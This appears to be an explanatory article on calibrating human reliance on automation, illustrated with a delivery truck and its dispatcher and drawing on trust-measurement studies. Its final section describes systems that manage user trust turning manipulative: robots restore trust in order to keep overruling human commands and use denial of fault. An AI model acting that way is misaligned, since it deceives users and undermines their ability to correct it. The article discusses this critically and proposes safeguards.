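With $V = L = 100$, $c = 10$ and $q = 0.85$, the bar is 0.85 − 10/200 = 0.80. A truck that succeeds 82 per cent of the time is worth relying on even though the dispatcher would succeed more often, because the average result is 64 points with the software and 60 by hand. If the cargo is worth ten times as much and the effort stays the same, the bar rises to 0.845, because the saved effort is smaller relative to what is at stake.

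The probability $p$ is specific to each run. A truck might succeed on 95 per cent of clear days and 60 per cent of foggy ones, and a dispatcher who knows only the truck's average success rate could easily rely on it in fog. Whether to cancel the run needs a separate check, because both ways of driving may be worse than leaving the truck in the depot.

The rule doesn't account for who is responsible for a failure. A person may need to make some decisions however good the machine is. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a robot that could either keep watching a target building or help evacuate a civilian. They would have the robot pass that choice to a human teammate.

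The rule also treats the user's skill as fixed. If a dispatcher who rarely drives gets worse at it and $q$ falls from 0.85 to 0.75, the bar falls to 0.70. A truck with a 72 per cent success rate now passes, but only because the dispatcher has got worse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that over-reliance may reduce learning and enjoyment of the task. Some people would rather do certain things themselves, and *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, asks about this preference. For someone who enjoys the work, $c$ is negative and the bar is higher than $q$.

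Finally, the rule scores each run separately, which hides errors that occur together. If 20 trucks each have an 80 per cent chance of success and fail independently, the company will lose half of them or more on about one day in 400. If they all depend on one map server that fails on a fifth of days, it will lose all 20 on those days. The average loss is the same, but a company that couldn't survive losing all 20 at once should keep some trucks under manual control.

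### Scoring what the user did

Suppose the company reviews 100 runs and works out for each one whether the truck cleared the bar.

| | Dispatcher relied on the truck | Dispatcher drove | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck cleared the bar | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Truck missed the bar | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Under-reliance is 7 out of 70, or 10 per cent, and over-reliance is 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent. A manager who looked only at total use would see almost nothing wrong, because the dispatcher relied on the truck 75 times, close to the ideal of 70. A dispatcher who chose 75 runs at random would have the same total, but under-reliance of about 25 per cent and over-reliance of about 75 per cent.

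A published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which runs it counts. As a share of all 100 runs, over-reliance is only 12 per cent, which sounds much milder, but mostly because the truck was seldom unfit. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that they missed 3.9 per cent of opportunities and were misled on 1.7 per cent. Those rates can't be compared with the dispatcher's unless "opportunity" means the same thing in both cases.

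One error may also do more harm than the other. Suppose trucks that clear the bar succeed 90 per cent of the time, so each needless takeover loses 20 points, and the others succeed 60 per cent of the time, so each mistaken reliance loses 40. The dispatcher has then lost 140 points through under-reliance and 480 through over-reliance, so the company should work on over-reliance first.

Experiments usually score whether people followed advice that turned out to be right, which is slightly different from whether they relied on it appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Ten of them counted following wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. This is reasonable when people have some way to spot an error. But it would be unfair to a dispatcher who relied on 70 trucks,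 each with a 90 per cent chance of success, because about seven would fail and each failure would count as over-reliance.

Another weakness, according to Raees and Papangelis, is that people may agree with advice only because they already held the same view. Suppose the software recommends the right route 80 times. The dispatcher had already chosen that route in 60 of these cases and switches to it in 8 of the other 20. Under-reliance is only 12 out of 80, or 15 per cent, even though the dispatcher corrected just 8 of 20 mistakes. Ten of the studies used this second figure, called relative AI reliance, which here is 40 per cent. Its counterpart, relative self-reliance, measures how often people who start out right keep their answer after receiving wrong advice.

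To calculate these figures, researchers have to ask people for a decision before showing them the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did. A dispatcher with 20 trucks would rarely work that way, and deciding first may change how carefully people consider the advice. Twenty of the studies also used participants without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI system. The scoring methods should apply to a dispatch office better than the rates do.

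### What other measures can show

Few organizations know the true chance of success for every run, so they often use measures that are easier to collect.

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Trust looked back on after the task | Misses changes during the task; people interpret the words differently |
| Continuous rating | Trust at the moments when the user reports it | Takes attention, and asking may change behaviour |
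| Takeovers | When the user stepped in | A necessary takeover and a needless one count the same |
| Share of actions left to the system | How much of the work it did | Doesn't show whether it did the right part |
| Checks of sources or sensors | Whether the user verified anything | Some checks are a waste of time |

The share of actions has the same defect as total use. A dispatcher who steers at 10 of 40 junctions gets the same score whether those were the ten most dangerous or the ten safest. Measuring how often the user checks the system can reveal a problem that the other behavioural measures miss. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that someone who relies heavily on a system and rarely verifies anything may be over-relying even when the usual scores look fine. For example, a dispatcher might approve launches without checking them when all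 the launches so far happen to have been good.

One way to track trust as it changes is to give users a rating scale that is always available. Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, gave 65 students a slider to rate their trust while they directed a robot arm in a simulated space station. The arm moved coloured cubes to a rack under one of two named algorithms. One always put the cube in the right place, and the other was wrong half the time. When participants adjusted their ratings, the ratings rose by an average of 16 points out of 100 under the reliable algorithm and fell by 15 under the unreliable one.

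The slider ratings therefore changed with performance, but participants moved the slider during only 556 of 2,061 grasps, mostly after seeing where the cube went. When they didn't move it, their trust may have been stable or they may have been busy. Ratings given after the outcome are also of little use for predicting whether someone is about to take over.

A company could fill the gaps by surveying its dispatchers more often, but this may change the behaviour it wants to measure. In *The Effect of Intermediate Trust Ratings on Automation Reliance*, 118 people identified drones in images with the help of an automated aid. Asking them to rate their trust during the task made them rely on the aid more and raised the trust they reported afterwards.

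Webb and Hunt would leave pop-up surveys out of dangerous missions and look for signs of trust in behaviour. In an experiment by their group, 22 people each worked with two mobile robots in a space of about 200 square metres, and the researchers deliberately interrupted communications. Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Tracking this match could give early warning that trust is slipping, but the evidence is a correlation from a small study, and the method would not help a dispatcher who never shares a space with the truck.

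### Why stated trust and behaviour part

The reliance rule suggests one reason why trust ratings predict behaviour poorly. Trust questions mostly concern $p$, but the decision to rely also depends on the user's own skill, the effort of doing the job by hand and the stakes. Two dispatchers may both give the truck an 80 per cent chance of success. If one succeeds 95 per cent of the time by hand and the other 70 per cent, their thresholds for relying on the truck are 0.90 and 0.65. The first should drive and the second should rely on the truck, even though they trust it equally.

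Convenience and social comfort also affect reliance. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) used interviews and think-aloud sessions to study how students chose between AI systems and human experts. The students trusted the experts more but relied more on the AI, largely because of social barriers to approaching an expert, which greater trust in experts wouldn't have removed.

Changes in trust can also make people's reliance on a system less appropriate. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. That explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when this was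 unwarranted.

This is a risk when designing the truck's reports. Saying that "the software sometimes mistakes a delivery van for the gang" helps a dispatcher who can see whether vans are nearby, but it may only make every past error seem excusable to one who can't.

Israelsen and Ahmed advise calibrating behaviour, partly because people rate their trust inconsistently and those who behave the same way may feel quite different levels of trust. Raees and Papangelis add that people can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, which fits the value-alignment experiments. The target should therefore be the rates of over- and under-reliance.

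Trust ratings can still help explain those rates. Clearer warnings might help a dispatcher who reported high trust in the 12 trucks that missed the bar, but not one who distrusted them and was too busy to step in. In *Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues reviewed 192 articles and found miscalibrated trust to be a recurring barrier, but concluded that researchers have not yet made trust calibration fully measurable.

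### How trust changes with experience

A single questionnaire can't distinguish a dispatcher whose trust is recovering from one whose trust is collapsing. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model around three earlier findings: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually affect it more than successes, and it stabilizes with repeated use.

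The model represents trust after task $i$ as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, with two parameters that work like running totals of good and bad experience. The prediction is the average of that distribution:

$$t_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i, \beta_i), \qquad \hat{t}_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \beta_i}$$

After each task, one of the totals grows:

$$\text{success: } \alpha_i = \alpha_{i-1} + w^s,\; \beta_i = \beta_{i-1} \qquad\quad \text{failure: } \alpha_i = \alpha_{i-1},\; \beta_i = \beta_{i-1} + w^f$$

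The weights $w^s$ and $w^f$ set how much a success and a failure count for a particular person. For example, a dispatcher might have $\alpha_0 = 8$, $\beta_0 = 2$, $w^s = 1$ and $w^f = 3$.

| Event | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Delivery succeeds | 9 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Delivery fails | 9 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Delivery succeeds | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |

It takes 14 successes in a row to bring trust back to where it was before the failure. For a dispatcher with long experience, and totals of 80 and 20, the same failure would lower trust only from 0.80 to 0.78.

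If the truck's reliability stays at $r$, predicted trust settles at

$$\frac{r w^s}{r w^s + (1-r) w^f}$$

For a truck that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, this dispatcher's trust settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. More experience doesn't close the gap, because each failure keeps counting three times as much as a success. A dispatcher who treated that 0.75 as the truck's chance of success would go on driving by hand with a bar of 0.80, although the truck clears it easily. (People may not use a trust scale that way, which is another reason to measure reliance separately.)

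Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones through 100 trials. The drones detected threats with 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliability, and participants rated their trust after every trial. To predict one person's trust, the model used data from the other 38, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. Guo and Yang had altered the earlier models to use only the drones' performance, so the comparison didn't test their full versions. The new model's error rose to 0.085 when it used a rating every 25 trials instead of every ten.

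The model fit most participants, but some people's trust swung widely, and four almost always reported very little trust whatever the drones did. The model also assumes that the automation's reliability is constant and that each result is immediate and either a success or a failure, and it gives every failure the same weight. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) contradicts the assumption of equal weight. In its memory task, 75 people answered first, saw an automated recommendation and then answered again. A failure by the automation reduced trust more when the person's final answer was wrong, and a success raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong.

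Users also have to notice what the system does. *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse the more they work with it* describes a study in which people worked with poor automation that improved, but received no direct feedback on its performance. The paper's explanation is that people who have learned to ignore a system stop checking it, so they never see it improve. A dispatcher who always drives by hand is in the same position unless the company reports how the software would have done. Reports from colleagues could also help. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams, so that people also adjust their trust after comparing it with a teammate's, on the assumption that teammates report honestly.

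### Estimating trust with few questions

In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) wanted to track a supervisor's trust while asking as few questions as possible. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated group of robots searching a square 50 kilometres wide for 30 survivors. Participants chose how far the robots spread out. A wide formation moved faster, but a narrow one detected survivors better. Participants also solved subtraction problems for points.

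Each person filled in a 14-question trust scale before every session, then reported rises and falls in trust in steps of 5 percentage points. The simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report. After a one-minute practice, the first full session provided data for fitting the models and the second provided data for testing them.

The models predict the next level of trust from the present level and the robots' recent success at finding survivors. They use separate coefficients for good and poor performance, so trust can fall faster than it rises, or the reverse. Williams and colleagues compared a model for each individual, one for the whole population and one for each of three groups:

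| Group | Share of participants | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | Roughly even response |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | Quick to lose trust, slow to gain it |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | Quick to gain trust, slow to lose it |

Williams and colleagues judged accuracy by the largest mean squared error for any participant in the second session. The population model did worst. The pessimistic and optimistic group models did better than even the individual models, which they attribute to individual models fitting the quirks of the first session too closely. That is plausible, but a group model that has to fit only a few similar people also has fewer chances of a very large error. The percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people (49 in all), so the optimistic group is tiny.

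The pessimistic group's coefficients are also odd. Performance has a negative effect on trust in both conditions, so the model predicts slightly lower trust when the robots do better, other things being equal. These people's trust probably depended on something other than recent performance. A dispatch system that assigned someone to this group might predict their ratings fairly well but have no basis for choosing how to respond.

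Neither this study nor Guo and Yang's tested whether people relied on the robots when they should have. The company can use an accurate estimate of trust to measure calibration only if it compares that estimate with what the truck can do.

### After a failure: repair trust or need less of it

Much of the research on failures is about how a machine can regain trust, and the evidence is mixed. Webb and Hunt cite a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies worked better soon after the failure, explanations worked less well when the failure was severe, and no method was best overall.

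Webb and Hunt propose aiming for trust that is good enough for the task at hand, which they call trust satisficing. When trust and the task don't match, the team can build or repair trust, dampen it (for example, by warning that a job may be beyond the robot), or give a person more control so that the job requires less trust. They want teams to agree before a mission on what should trigger such a change. For example, an unreliable drone flying near civilians would hand control back, while a slow rover mapping an empty building could carry on alone.

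The reliance rule shows how the last response works. With $V = L = 100$, the truck needs an 80 per cent chance of success to justify relying on it unsupervised. If the dispatcher can watch the run and step in early, the loss from a failure falls to 40 points, but watching takes attention worth 5 points. Relying under supervision is then worth $100p - 40(1-p) - 5$, which exceeds the 60 points from driving by hand when $p$ is above 0.75. A truck that has dropped to 77 per cent after a fault can therefore stay in service under supervision without anyone having to persuade the dispatcher that it is as good as before.

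Whether to repair trust depends on what caused the failure. If a sensor failed and a technician has replaced it, the truck's chance of success has recovered, and it is reasonable to show the dispatcher the repair and the next few results. If the planner misjudged the gang, the dispatcher's lower trust may be correct, and the planner should be repaired instead.

Webb and Hunt haven't tested their proposed framework as a whole. Their term "good enough" also needs care, because they speak of boosting trust to the level a mission requires, and a mission's needs don't make a robot more reliable. If a delivery requires 90 per cent reliability and the truck is 75 per cent reliable, the company should change the delivery or the level of supervision and leave the dispatcher's trust where it is.

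### When managing trust becomes manipulation

A system that estimates its user's trust and acts to change it could learn to gain trust that its performance doesn't justify. There are known ways to influence trust. In a pilot study reported in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people trusted a robot more when it interacted responsively, provided communication worked, but task accuracy did not reliably differ. Webb and Hunt describe work by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which what people were told about a chatbot changed how trustworthy and effective they thought it was.

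In *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, Li and Zhang (2023) simulated rescue robots that inferred a person's trust from the timing and content of the commands they received. When trust was low, the robots tried to restore it, for instance by explaining a decision, so that they could keep overruling instructions they judged mistaken. Sixteen students tried this system and another in which the robots' autonomy stayed fixed at a level based on the trust students had reported. With trust repair, teams avoided a gas explosion in nearly every trial and sent fewer commands than with fixed autonomy. All 16 students preferred the trust-repair system, though two still wanted a manual override.

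The result is encouraging, but the task favoured the robots because only they could detect the gas. The same technique would help a robot with a broken gas sensor keep overruling people who were right, a case the experiment didn't include. Li and Zhang's list of repair strategies includes denial, in which the robot acknowledges an error but says it wasn't at fault. A robot rewarded for restoring trust would have no incentive to deny fault only when the denial was true.

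The most important safeguard is therefore choosing the right target to optimise. Suppose a new reassuring message leads the dispatcher in the earlier table to rely on 66 of the 70 good trucks instead of 63, and on 19 of the 30 bad ones instead of 12. Use rises from 75 to 85 runs, and trust probably rises too. Under-reliance falls from 10 to 6 per cent, but over-reliance rises from 40 to 63 per cent. At the earlier point values, the company gains 60 points from the extra good trucks and loses 280 from the extra bad ones. A designer would keep the message if the target were trust or use, but drop it if the target counted both kinds of error.

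The facts a user receives shouldn't depend on the system's estimate of their trust. The truck may explain a failure at greater length to a worried dispatcher, but it should report the same failures and the same forecast to everyone. It should lower trust as readily as it raises it. The company can check this by comparing how often warnings follow bad results with how often reassurances follow good ones. If the truck apologizes, it should also give the dispatcher evidence about the next run, because an apology provides none.

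Users should know that the system is estimating their trust, see the estimate and be able to switch the adjustments off without losing the forecasts. They should also have the override that two of Li and Zhang's participants asked for, since a user who can't refuse can't act on well-founded distrust. Someone with no stake in how much people use the trucks should evaluate the system. They could withhold the trust messages from a random half of the dispatchers and compare both error rates with those of the other half.
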